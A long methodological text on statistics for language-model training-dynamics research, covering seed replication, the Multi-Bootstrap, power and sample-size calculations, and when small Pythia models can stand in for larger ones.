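The main error in these calculations is false replication, which means treating repeated measurements of the same run as if they came from separate runs. Using the number of tokens, prompts, heads or checkpoints as n, instead of the number of runs, makes the interval too narrow.

Suppose n runs all take the same test of m items. The variance of their average score is roughly

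run variance/n + item variance/m

Adding test items shrinks only the second term. Once that term is small, a longer test makes almost no difference to the total error.

Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, measured both kinds of error in one experiment. They trained a network to estimate where a person is looking from an image of the eye, using five seeds. They then compared a new method of ranking pixels by importance with an old one on 2,996 images. For each method, they deleted the top-ranked pixels and measured how many degrees the predicted gaze moved. The table shows how much further it moved with the new method than with the old one. The last column gives the t-interval calculated from their published spreads.

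| Pixels deleted | Difference | 95% interval from resampling images | 95% interval from the five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.97° | +1.88 to +2.07 | +1.39 to +2.55 |
| 60% | +0.87° | +0.77 to +0.98 | −0.17 to +1.91 |
| 80% | −0.48° | −0.53 to −0.42 | −1.65 to +0.69 |
| 90% | −0.35° | −0.39 to −0.32 | −1.44 to +0.74 |

The seed interval is about six times as wide as the image interval in the first row and about 30 times as wide in the last. In the first row, both intervals support the new method. In the other rows, the five training runs don't show that either method is better, but someone who counted images instead of runs would conclude that the new method is better at 60% and worse at 80% and 90%.

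When the study had only three seeds, the two intervals also disagreed at 70%. Bin Zaqy and Bent note that more training runs, not more images, resolved the disagreement. They saw something similar in a network that estimates the time of day from photographs of plants. In one trained model, the sign of a pixel's importance correctly predicted the direction of the change 66.1% of the time (chance is 50%), pooled over up to 100 pixels from each of 767 photographs. After retraining, the rate was 48.7%.

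Attention heads raise the same problem, since the heads in one model train together on the same data. For n runs with m heads each, the effective number of independent heads is

nm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between heads in the same run. Three 410M Pythia models have 1,152 heads in all. With a modest correlation of 0.2, they are worth about 15 independent heads, and no number of extra heads per model could raise that above 15.

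Checkpoints are even less independent, because each one continues training from the one before. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* tested whether language models benefit from 500 steps of training on artificial sequences, mainly interleaved brackets, before they see ordinary text. It ran each recipe only once in most settings, and called a gain stable if its average over the last six checkpoints was larger than the standard deviation across them. In the setting it repeated, the synthetic training easily met this rule with the first seed, lowering the loss on a test of recalling word lists by 0.073 with a standard deviation of 0.024 across checkpoints, but it raised the loss by 0.014 with the second seed.

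Averaging over checkpoints is still worthwhile because it smooths out short-term fluctuations. On a grammar test, the effect at the final checkpoint had the opposite sign to the six-checkpoint average in 6 of the study's 12 combinations of model size and training text. However, averaging only gives a more accurate estimate for a single run, so n is still 1.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

Sometimes the supply of test items is limited as well as the supply of runs. Sellam and colleagues devised the Multi-Bootstrap for this case. An ordinary bootstrap resamples only the test items, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. The Multi-Bootstrap draws both seeds and items this way:

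1. Put the results in a grid, with a row for each test item and a column for each seed.
2. Draw as many columns as there are seeds, with replacement.
3. Draw as many rows as there are items, with replacement, and use the same rows for every seed.
4. Average the selected results, and repeat the whole procedure about 1,000 times.

The variation among these averages estimates the combined uncertainty from seeds and items. To compare two recipes, the program records the difference between them in each repeat. The share of repeats in which the difference has the wrong sign is a one-sided p-value.

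Sellam and colleagues tried this on gender bias, using two groups of 25 BERT models trained on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. One group started as ordinary BERT models and then trained on this text for 50,000 extra steps, while the other trained on it from the start. The bias score measured how closely each model's treatment of pronouns followed the real gender balance of 60 occupations. It was 0.256 in the first group and 0.192 in the second.

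| What the bootstrap resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

With 25 seeds per group, the limited list of occupations was apparently the larger source of uncertainty. The bias score has one value per occupation, so the team resampled occupations rather than the test's 720 sentences. Resampling only the seeds would have given a result that looked certain but might not hold for other occupations. Induction-head studies can mostly avoid this problem by generating more random strings.

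The Multi-Bootstrap needs a reasonable number of seeds. Sellam and colleagues proved that it works as the numbers of seeds and test items grow, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it works with three seeds. Three seeds can produce only ten different resamples. The probability that a resample consists of the lowest run three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7%, and the same is true of the highest run. This is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so if test items add little error, the interval extends from the lowest run to the highest.

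For a symmetric distribution, all three runs fall on the same side of the true average a quarter of the time, so the supposed 95% interval captures the average only 75% of the time. Its coverage rises to about 85% with five seeds, 90% with ten and 93% with 25, using a normal approximation. No bootstrap that resamples the runs can avoid this problem, because three runs provide very little information about the likely result of a fourth.

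With fewer than about ten seeds, it is safer to average each run over its test items and calculate a t-interval from the run averages. That interval treats the test items as fixed, so if they are also scarce, a separate bootstrap over items estimates how much uncertainty they add.

### Detecting a shift in timing

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The usual target is 80%, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. To detect a shift of size δ between two recipes with the same spread s, each recipe needs about

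n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (s/δ)²

runs. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Halving the shift quadruples the number of runs.

A spread of 0.20 doublings (0.06 on a base-10 log scale, or about 15%) is near the top of the range that Aoyama and colleagues found for induction heads. With that spread, detecting a 10% delay (0.14 doublings) takes about 33 runs per recipe. For a 25% delay (0.32 doublings), the formula gives 6 runs per recipe, but it treats the spread as known. Allowing for the need to estimate the spread raises the number to 7, which gives 79% power, or 8, which gives 85%.

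Detecting a large shift takes far fewer seeds. In the same experiments, raising the context size from 256 to 1,024 tokens at batch size 16 cut the formation step by about half. Three runs per recipe would be enough to detect a change of that size.

The formula squares the spread, which is only an estimate, so an error in it has a large effect on the number of runs. The pooled spread for induction heads was about 10%, with an interval from 7% to 17%. For a 10% delay, the pooled estimate gives about 17 runs per recipe, but the interval gives a range from about 9 to 45. A pilot study with three seeds would leave the number far more uncertain, so it makes sense to plan for a spread somewhat larger than the estimate.

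A result may fail to reach significance only because the study had too few runs. With three runs per recipe and a spread of 0.20 doublings, the 95% interval for the shift extends about 0.45 doublings either way. Even if two recipes have identical measured averages, their true averages could differ by more than a third.

Existing runs can reduce the number of new runs needed. When the groups have different sizes, the variance of the difference is s² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂). If a public suite already has ten runs of the baseline, six runs of the new recipe give 83% power to detect a 25% delay, about the same as 16 new runs split equally between baseline and recipe. The old runs are a fair baseline only if the new ones use the same code, data, schedule and checkpoint spacing, because any difference besides the recipe change being tested could account for the delay.

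Testing many structures at once requires more runs. If a researcher tests 20 structures for a shift and none has shifted, on average one will still appear significant at the 5% level. The simplest correction divides that level by 20, which raises the constant from 15.7 to about 30 and nearly doubles the number of runs needed.

### Pairing runs by seed

If both recipes use the same seeds, a researcher can subtract within each pair before averaging. The variance of a difference within one pair is

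2s² × (1 − r)

where r is the correlation between the two recipes across seeds. The number of pairs needed is therefore about 15.7 × (1 − r) × (s/δ)², plus about two for small samples. In the example of a 10% delay with a spread of 0.20 doublings, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the requirement from 33 runs per recipe to about 19 pairs, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to about 9.

Pairing works best when both versions come from the same trained model. Sellam and colleagues compared each of their 25 original BERT models before and after the extra 50,000 steps. Bias scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 before and from 0.0 to 0.4 after, so the two groups overlapped. But most models improved, and the average improvement was 0.162, with a p-value of 0.001.

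When both recipes train from scratch, sharing a seed may help much less. It can fix the initial weights and data order if the architecture and code stay the same, but only the data order if the recipes need networks of different shapes. Even when both are fixed, Kwok and colleagues showed that changing one weight early in training can lead two runs to different solutions, and a new recipe is a much larger change.

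Pairing does some harm in small studies when the correlation is low. A paired test has n − 1 degrees of freedom and an unpaired test has 2n − 2, so the paired test uses a larger critical value of t. The paired interval is typically narrower only when the correlation is above about 0.58 with three seeds, 0.31 with five and 0.14 with ten. Researchers should choose the test before they see the results, because picking whichever gives the smaller p-value produces extra false findings.

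The pre-pretraining study repeated one 3-billion-parameter setting with three seeds. Each new seed changed the initial weights and the order of the ordinary training text.

| Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average benchmark score, baseline | 54.3 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Gain from pre-pretraining | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| Grammar score, baseline | 79.7 | 80.2 | 81.3 |
| Change from pre-pretraining | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |

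The baseline benchmark scores span 0.5 points, while the paired gains span 0.2. The paired interval is about 1.8 ± 0.3 points and the unpaired one is 1.8 ± 0.5, so the gain is clear either way. These scores imply a correlation of about 0.9 between the recipes, but three pairs are far too few to trust that estimate. The usual standard error for a correlation can't be calculated from three pairs, because it has n − 3 in its denominator.

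The difference in grammar score changed sign between seeds. Its paired interval runs from −1.3 to +1.8 points, which rules out a large effect in either direction, but the true effect could be positive, negative or zero. A study that used only the third seed could have reported an improvement of almost a point.

### Which structure forms first

An order claim compares two formation times within each run, so differences in the overall pace of the runs largely cancel out. The simplest check is the sign test, which calculates how often a result this one-sided would occur if the order were a coin toss. If A comes before B in all n runs, the two-sided p-value is

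p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

In a two-sided sign test, the p-value when every run agrees is 0.0625 for five runs and 0.031 for six, so a unanimous result first reaches significance at the 0.05 level with six seeds. If one run disagrees, significance requires nine runs in total, and if two disagree, it requires twelve.

The sign test ignores the size of the gaps, so it can discard useful information. Suppose A precedes B by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 doublings in three runs. A t-test on those gaps gives p = 0.009, whereas the sign test gives p = 0.25. The t-test assumes that the gaps are roughly normally distributed, which nobody can check with three values.

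A significant result establishes only that A usually comes first. If A comes first in all six of six runs, B could still come first in up to 39% of runs. Runs in which both structures appear between the same two checkpoints don't count towards n, so coarse checkpoints can leave a ten-seed study with only two or three usable runs. The measures used to date A and B also have to be comparable. Recall accuracy rises later than the prefix-matching score for the same induction head, so a researcher who dated A by one and B by the other could find the same order in every run purely because of the choice of scores.

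The sign test can also treat different settings as replicates if the claim is about settings in general. In the pre-pretraining study, the loss on the word-list test fell in all 12 combinations of model size and training text, and the grammar score rose in 9. If the combinations are independent, the p-values are 0.0005 for the loss and 0.15 for the grammar score. The consistent drop in loss is better evidence for the recall effect than the three seeds at one setting, only two of which showed it. However, models of the same size may have shared initial weights, so there could be fewer than 12 independent comparisons.

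### The share of runs that acquire a structure

If every run acquires the structure, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of n runs fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n once n is above about ten. The limit is 63% after three runs without a failure, 45% after five, 26% after ten and 11% after 25. Induction heads formed in all 18 of the repeated runs by Aoyama and colleagues, but the average failure rate across those settings could still be as high as 15%. Showing that fewer than 5% of runs fail takes 59 runs without a failure, and showing that fewer than 1% fail takes 299.

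A related calculation gives the number of runs needed to find a rare outcome. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one run with an outcome that occurs at rate p, n has to be at least

log(0.05)/log(1 − p)

In Yang and Park's experiment, 5.4% of runs reached the higher accuracy. Someone repeating it would need 54 runs for a 95% chance of getting at least one such run. Yang and Park's 278 runs are enough to estimate the rate fairly well, with an interval from about 3% to 9%.

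For two recipes with success rates p and q, the number of runs per recipe needed for 80% power is about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(p − q)²

Distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 70% one takes about 21 runs of each recipe. Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small counts, is stricter and requires about 28. With three runs of each recipe, Fisher's test can't reach significance at the 5% level, even if all three runs succeed under one recipe and all three fail under the other.

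These numbers are large because each run contributes only a yes or a no. Comparing average scores usually takes fewer runs than dividing the scores at a threshold if they form one continuous group, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs needed if they form two real clusters.

### How timing changes with model size

For a trend across sizes, researchers can plot the log of formation time against the log of parameter count and fit a straight line. With n seeds at each size, the standard error of the slope is

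s/√(n × Σ(x − x̄)²)

where x is the base-2 log of each model size and the sum covers the sizes. For the five PolyPythias sizes, from 14M to 410M, the sum is 14.7. With a spread of 0.14 doublings and one seed per size, the 95% interval for the slope is ± 0.12 doublings of formation time per doubling of model size. With ten seeds per size, it is ± 0.02.

The range of sizes matters as much as the number of seeds. Even one seed at each of the five sizes would be enough to detect a strong trend, such as a log-log slope of −0.5, where formation time halves whenever the model grows fourfold.

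Extra seeds don't help if the points depart from the line for reasons other than seed variation. A larger model usually has more layers and heads, and often a different learning rate, and any of these differences could move one size off the trend in every seed. The unit of replication is then the model size, so fifty runs at five sizes count as five data points. A simple precaution is to average the runs at each size and fit the line to those averages. With five sizes, this leaves three degrees of freedom, regardless of the number of seeds.

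### What each number of seeds can support

In the table below, s is the between-seed spread on a log scale. Values in the shift row are for unpaired runs and 80% power. If s is 0.20 doublings, the smallest detectable delay is about 54% with three seeds per recipe, 32% with five, 20% with ten and 12% with 25. Values in the size row are for a straight line across the five PolyPythias sizes, with the stated number of seeds at each size.

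| Claim | What the entry shows | 1 seed | 3 seeds | 5 seeds | 10 seeds | 25 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It typically forms at time T | 95% interval around the average | None | ± 2.5s | ± 1.2s | ± 0.72s | ± 0.41s |
| Its timing varies by so much | True spread as a multiple of the estimate | None | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 0.78 to 1.4 |
| A forms before B | Exceptions allowed by the sign test | Cannot reach p < 0.05 | Cannot reach p < 0.05 | Cannot reach p < 0.05 | 1 | 7 |
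| A changed recipe shifts the timing | Smallest detectable shift, seeds per recipe | None | 3.1s | 2.0s | 1.3s | 0.81s |
| Every run acquires it | Failure rate still possible after no failures | 95% | 63% | 45% | 26% | 11% |
| More runs acquire it under one recipe | Successes needed if the other recipe has none | Cannot reach p < 0.05 | Cannot reach p < 0.05 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 25 |
| Timing changes with model size | 95% interval for the slope, per doubling of size | ± 0.83s | ± 0.33s | ± 0.24s | ± 0.17s | ± 0.10s |

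## When a small model can stand in for a large one

A researcher who trains small models to learn about a large one faces two sources of error. Small runs differ from one another by chance, and small models as a group may differ from the large one. The expected squared error of the estimate is

b² + s²/n

where b is the transfer error (the systematic difference between what the small and large models would show), s is the between-seed spread and n is the number of small runs. More seeds shrink only the second term.

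Suppose the researcher wants to know when a structure typically forms in the large model. The table gives times in base-10 logs and uses s = 0.06, or about 15%, which is near the top of the range for induction heads.

| Transfer error b | Error with 1 small run | 3 small runs | 10 small runs | 100 small runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| 0.02 | 0.063 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.021 |
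| 0.05 | 0.078 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.117 | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.100 |

A single run of the large model has no transfer error, so its only error is the 0.06 from seed noise. Ten small runs have about half that error if the transfer error b is 0.02, but a much larger error if b is 0.10. The two options have equal error when b is about 0.057. If b is larger than 0.06, no number of small runs can match one large run.

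### Estimating the transfer error

Extra seeds at one size give no information about b because they all share the same transfer error. Estimating b requires training at more than one size.

Comparing the small runs directly with the large model takes several large runs. With ten small runs and one large one, the 95% interval for b is about ± 0.12, too wide to distinguish a harmless 0.02 from a ruinous 0.10. Three large runs narrow it only to ± 0.08, and a researcher who has three large runs could average those instead.

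The alternative is to measure the trend across several small sizes and extend it. Ten runs at each of the five PolyPythias sizes use almost exactly as much compute as one 6.9B run on the same text. If log formation time is linear in log model size, those fifty runs predict the time at 6.9B to within about 0.07, compared with 0.12 for the single large run. But this assumes the trend stays linear over another 17-fold increase in size, which the small runs can't confirm.

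### Induction heads and model size

The best evidence that timing can transfer between model sizes is a law fitted by Aoyama and colleagues, which uses batch size and context size to predict how many training steps pass before induction heads form. They first included model size as a third factor, but dropped it because its exponent was −0.003 (p = 0.97). The formula predicted timing in held-out models about as well without model size.

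A p-value of 0.97 doesn't show that size has no effect. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from −0.13 to 0.125, so the transfer error from 410M to 6.9B could be anywhere from −0.16 to +0.15. The best estimate is close to zero, but the data don't rule out a value that would make ten small runs worse than one large run.

The interval is wide partly because the fit included few large models. Of the 35 models, 29 were the team's own, with 50M, 125M or 350M parameters. The other six were Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B, all with the same batch and context size. Pythia's checkpoints around the relevant point are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so each gap spans about 0.3 log units, which is five times the assumed spread between seeds.

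The result also depends a little on the score used to date formation. With the average rank of the correct token among the model's predictions, the size exponent was 0.13, which means a model ten times as large would take 35% more steps. That estimate isn't significant either (p = 0.19), but it is less reassuring than the one for the prefix-matching score.

Even if size has no effect, using the law to convert between recipes adds its own error. For the six recipes that Aoyama and colleagues repeated with three seeds, the law's predictions differ from the observed averages by about 0.10 log units (root mean square), more than the spread between seeds. The largest error was at a batch size of 16 and a context of 2,048, where induction heads formed 51% later than predicted. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that very long contexts may eventually delay formation, because the model has to find the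 right token among more candidates.

It is safer to give the small model the same batch size and context length as the large one. The law predicts about 2,900 steps, or 48 million tokens, at a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024. With Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and context length of 2,048, it predicts about 410 steps, or 860 million tokens. A researcher who used the first settings for a small model and the second for a large one could easily mistake this difference for an effect of model size.

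The timing of other attention heads may still depend on model size. Trott found a size coefficient of −0.18 (standard error 0.05) for the time at which previous-token heads first appear. If time and size are both logs with the same base, as seems likely, these heads appear 34% earlier in a model ten times as large. Extending that trend from 410M to 6.9B would make them appear 0.22 log units earlier. An induction head needs a previous-token head to work, yet the two seem to depend on size differently, so a transfer error measured for one structure can't be assumed to hold for another.

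### Circuits and behaviour across sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits through training in Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B parameters. A circuit is a small part of a network that can perform a task on its own. To find one, they scored every connection between components and searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when the rest of the network received activations from an altered sentence.

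In one of four tasks, models had to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Name-mover heads, which copy the right name into the output, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training at every model size that learned the task. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models. Models from 160M to 2.8B parameters used broadly the same algorithm for this task, and kept using it even when some heads stopped contributing and others replaced them.

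This is good evidence for a claim such as "name-mover heads form early in training", but much weaker evidence for exactly when they form. The range from 2 to 8 billion tokens spans 0.6 log units, ten times the spread assumed in the table, and the study had one run per size.

Learning speed also didn't change steadily with size. Models from 410M to 2.8B learned the names task fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned it at about the same rate as the 160M model. Extrapolating from the 160M and 410M models would have led to the wrong prediction that the largest models learn fastest.

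The 160M model did not use duplicate-token heads, which detect that a name has occurred before, but larger models did. Larger models' circuits also had more components, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. A small model can therefore show the main steps of an algorithm, but it does not reliably show how many heads a larger model uses to carry them out.

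Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often the training data requires them. Every Pythia model trains on the same data, which would explain why models of different sizes learn these skills at similar times. They warn that they studied only one model family and tasks simple enough for small models. Harder tasks could allow a wider range of algorithms.

The order in which models learn simple word statistics transfers more widely. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared 1,418 checkpoints from models with 14M to 12B parameters. They calculated how well each model's predictions matched n-gram probabilities, which estimate the next word from only the few words before it. The match peaked first for single-word frequencies, then for pairs of words, and then for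 longer sequences. This order held at every size and in two non-transformer architectures, Mamba and RWKV.

Here too, the order of the phases transferred across model sizes better than the amount of change did. Larger models moved further away from single-word and word-pair statistics later in training, so a small model would show the right sequence of phases but understate how far a large one moves from those statistics.

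### What high correlations can hide

Van der Wal and colleagues compared the five PolyPythias sizes over training and found close agreement. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read linguistic information such as parts of speech from the models' internal representations. The average correlation between sizes was 0.99 for the probes' accuracy (F1 score), 0.98 for how efficiently the representations encoded the information, and 0.94 for how much the representations changed between checkpoints. They conclude that small models are strongly indicative of larger ones.

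A high correlation is fair evidence that two training curves have the same general shape, but it is a poor test of timing. Suppose a score jumps from 0 to 1 at step 1,000 in one model and at step 2,000 in another. Across Pythia's 154 checkpoints, the two curves have a correlation of 0.95 because they differ at only one checkpoint, even though the second model took twice as long to make the jump, a transfer error of 0.30 log units. The published correlations also combine seven language tasks into one series, so part of the agreement reflects that some tasks are harder than others at every model size.

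The team also tested whether a training map from a small model transfers to a larger one. They fitted a hidden Markov model to the weight statistics of one small model size, then used it to assign each checkpoint of the 410M runs to one of its states. With these assignments, they repeated their regression of the 410M runs' final accuracy on the number of checkpoints in each state.

| Size used to define the states | Variance in 410M accuracy explained |
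|---|---|
| 14M | 18% |
| 31M | 97% |
| 70M | 97% |
| 160M | 96% |
| 410M | 99% |

These percentages overstate how much the small models predict. The regression had up to four independent predictors and was fitted to the same ten 410M runs whose final accuracies it was meant to explain. The two outlier runs again account for nearly all the variance. The 18% for the 14M states is no better than chance, since two unrelated predictors would explain 22% on average with ten runs.

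The result shows that states learned from ordinary 31M runs can pick out abnormal runs at 410M, which could be useful for quality control. But using them this way doesn't save much training, because the maps give reliable predictions only after at least 120,000 steps, or 84% of each large run.

### Where small models mislead

A small model most clearly fails as a stand-in when it can't form the structure at all. Tigges and colleagues found that the 70M Pythia never learned the names task. When Zhao and colleagues tested models on sequences longer than those in training, one-layer models failed at any width. The transfer error is not meaningful here because the small model has no formation time to compare. A model that can barely form the structure is more dangerous, because a few seeds succeed and their timing may look like a usable measurement.

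Small models can also develop problems that larger ones don't have. In PolyPythias, average benchmark accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M, and fell most in the smallest models. Van der Wal and colleagues link this to earlier work on saturation, in which the model's internal representation has too few dimensions for its output table. Anyone studying late training at 14M would see the decline across seeds, and running more seeds wouldn't reveal that it doesn't occur at 410M.

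Other patterns may move beyond the end of training as models grow. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) tracked a pattern in the weights that it calls pockets. Late waves of pockets peaked at step 84,000 in the 70M Pythia, step 108,000 at 160M and step 116,000 at 410M. The 1B and 1.4B models had no late wave. Extending the trend in the three smaller models puts the peak at about step 140,000 for 1B and 149,000 for 1.4B, near the end of training at step 143,000. This is only a rough guess from three points, but the waves could be late in the larger models rather than absent.

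Some problems may appear only at larger sizes. Both unstable PolyPythias runs were at 410M, so a study limited to 160M would have found no loss spikes. Fehlauer and colleagues found that runs with different seeds reconverge late in training for larger models but not for the smallest ones.

### Width and variation between seeds

The equation for small-model error has a close counterpart in research on network width, the number of values each layer computes for each input. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained networks of many widths on images and text, and averaged the predictions of networks with the same width but different initial weights. Averaging removes the error due to the choice of seed, which they call variance. Bias is their term for the gap that remains between that average and an infinitely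 wide network.

Variance fell in inverse proportion to width. But in narrow networks the bias was much larger than the variance, and on harder tasks a large ensemble of narrow networks did worse than one wide network. The b² term was therefore much larger than s²/n, although these results are for loss rather than formation time.

The width needed to make the bias negligible depended on the task. About 128 was enough for a simple image dataset and about 512 for the harder ImageNet, but language modelling on Wikipedia text took about 4,000. For comparison, the 410M Pythia model has a width of 1,024 and the 6.9B model 4,096. The widths Vyas and colleagues found don't apply exactly to Pythia, because they used µP, a method for adjusting initial weights and learning rates to the width, and the Pythia models were trained without it.

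Narrow and wide language models also had nearly the same loss early in training, then diverged. The losses of wider models stayed close to each other for longer. Small models should therefore be most reliable for studying structures that form early, which fits the evidence on induction heads.

If wider networks vary less between seeds, a single large run is more informative. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) derives that random fluctuations scale as 1/√width. If formation times followed the same rule, the 6.9B Pythia would have half the spread of the 410M model, because it is four times as wide. One large run would then have an error of 0.03 instead of 0.06, and ten small runs would have a smaller error only if b was below about 0.023.

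However, a larger model is usually deeper as well as wider. According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), the leading fluctuations scale with depth divided by width. That ratio is 0.012 for the 70M Pythia (6 layers, width 512), 0.023 for the 410M model (24 layers, width 1,024) and 0.008 for the 6.9B model (32 layers, width 4,096). By this measure, the 410M model should vary more than the 70M one. The calculation is for simpler networks without attention, so it may not explain the irregular timing at 410M, but it is a reason to doubt that every increase in size reduces the spread.

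Variation between seeds doesn't fall steadily as models grow. In PolyPythias, the spread across seeds in when the second phase change occurred was 9% of the average step at 14M parameters, 11% at 70M, 4% at 160M and 69% at 410M. *Physics of Language Models* trained eight seeds of a 1.3B model on 100 billion tokens and found large differences on many benchmarks, even when only the initial weights varied, though HellaSwag scores and perplexity were relatively stable. Whether large models need fewer seeds therefore depends on what the researcher is measuring.

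### Loss curves that match across sizes

Later work found a much closer match between sizes, but it measured progress as the fraction of training completed. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained each model for the length that gives the lowest loss for its compute, so larger models trained for longer. They plotted each loss curve against the fraction completed, after subtracting the part of the loss that no model could remove and dividing the rest by its final value. The curves for different sizes matched almost exactly.

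A simple scaling law explains why. Suppose the loss after t tokens in a model with p parameters is

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

where L₀ is the unavoidable loss. The best training length for a given amount of compute keeps the second and third terms in a fixed ratio. As the model grows, both shrink by the same factor, which cancels when each curve is divided by its own final value. The remaining formula depends on the fraction of training completed but not on model size.

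In runs where the learning rate fell to zero, the differences between model sizes were smaller than those between seeds for up to the last half of training. Part of this close match comes from dividing each run's loss by its final value, which removes some of that run's random variation. *Abra* (2026) found a similar match in image generators, with differences between sizes at or below seed noise after the first 15% of training.

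These results don't show that structures form at the same time in small and large models. Loss combines thousands of skills, and the first 15% of training may include the period in which a structure forms. The comparison also depends on whether time is measured in tokens or as a fraction of training. At 20 tokens per parameter, 2 billion tokens is 24% of training for a 410M model but only 1.4% for a 6.9B model. If induction heads form at about the same token count in both, they form at very different points on the matching loss curves.

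The loss curves are still a useful check on the experiment. Qiu and colleagues found that the curves stopped matching across widths when every model used the same learning rate, even among small models whose final losses were almost identical. If a researcher's curves don't match, the training settings may be at fault, and the problem could be mistaken for an effect of model size on timing.

### Choosing a structure to study small

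Before using a small model in place of a large one, it is worth checking that it performs the task about as well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied circuits in Pythia models of five sizes. The four models from 160M to 1.4B answered at least 92.9% of test items correctly. The 70M model answered only 30% to 67% correctly, and several of its circuit measurements differed from those of the larger models. An accuracy test takes very little compute and would have flagged the 70M model before any circuit analysis.

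The claim should also hold across seeds at the small size. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) followed a grammatical mechanism in ten 410M Pythia runs and one 1B run. In the ordinary 410M runs, the behaviour generally appeared first and the mechanism then became concentrated in fewer components, so it makes sense to look for that order in a larger model. But the three most important heads changed during training in every run, so a list of heads doesn't describe even one small model throughout its training.

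Similar results at two model sizes are encouraging, but two sizes can't reveal a curved trend. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, attention heads that help with ambiguous words began to appear at similar times in the 14M and 410M Pythia models. A third size, especially one close to the model of interest, would make the case for transfer much stronger.

Small models are the best stand-ins for large ones when the structure being studied forms early, appears in every small run, and emerges at similar times across three or more model sizes. They are a risky choice if some seeds fail, the share that succeeds changes with size, or the effect changes direction. For example, the grammar effect in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* changed sign between seeds, training texts and model sizes, so even a precise estimate from one small model would be little help in predicting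 the effect at the next size up.

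## Dividing a fixed budget between size and seeds

To divide a compute budget, a researcher first estimates the between-seed spread from a public suite or a pilot. Comparing that spread with the likely transfer error shows whether more seeds or a larger model would improve the answer more. The researcher then spends most of the compute on runs at the chosen sizes and holds the rest in reserve until the first results are in. The researcher should fix the rule for spending the reserve before seeing those results.

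### Finding a spread to plan with

A public multi-seed suite lets a study estimate the variation between seeds without training new models, but the estimate applies only to the suite's own training recipe. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) measured how much the loss of small language models varied between seeds, and found that the standard deviation was up to three times larger with higher learning rates or smaller batches. The number of runs a study needs grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a plan based on the less variable settings could provide only a ninth of the runs that the more variable ones require.

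Some studies train no repeats and rely on another study's estimate of the noise between seeds. *SPICE* (2026), which proposes a way to train one model across many machines, ran each configuration once and used the compute to tune the training settings. It cites another study for the likely noise, in which the loss of 134M models had a standard deviation of at most 0.011 across four seeds. If that figure also applies to SPICE's models, two single runs have to differ by about 0.03 before the gap is significant, and SPICE reports losses to the nearest 0.01.

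If no public suite matches the recipe, a pilot of three to five seeds is enough. Five runs with 70M parameters and 10 billion tokens per run together take 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 2% of a 10^21 FLOP budget. The plan should allow for a larger spread across seeds than the pilot shows. The pilot runs can count towards the final sample if the recipe and the timing rule stay the same and the researcher has used the pilot only to choose the number of runs.

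Copying a half-trained model looks like a cheaper pilot, because the copies share the cost of early training. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, did this with small character-level models, training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. The copies' predictions disagreed less than those of independent seeds. The share of disagreement lost was about

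0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

where b/T is the fraction of training the copies had in common. Copying halfway through loses 63% of the disagreement, and copying after 5% still loses 23%. The paper suggests using this law to estimate the full spread from copies before paying for a multi-seed experiment. That may work for predictions, but it is a poor way to plan a study of formation times. All the copies inherit whatever formed before they separated, so the spread in its formation time would be zero.

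### What limits the answer

The average of n small runs has a seed error of s/√n, where s is the spread across seeds. This error falls below the transfer error b once n exceeds (s/b)². If s is 0.06 on a base-10 log scale, that takes more than nine runs when b is 0.02, but only two when b is 0.05. After that, additional compute is better used on models closer to the target size. Researchers rarely know b beforehand, which is the main reason to train at least one model at the target size.

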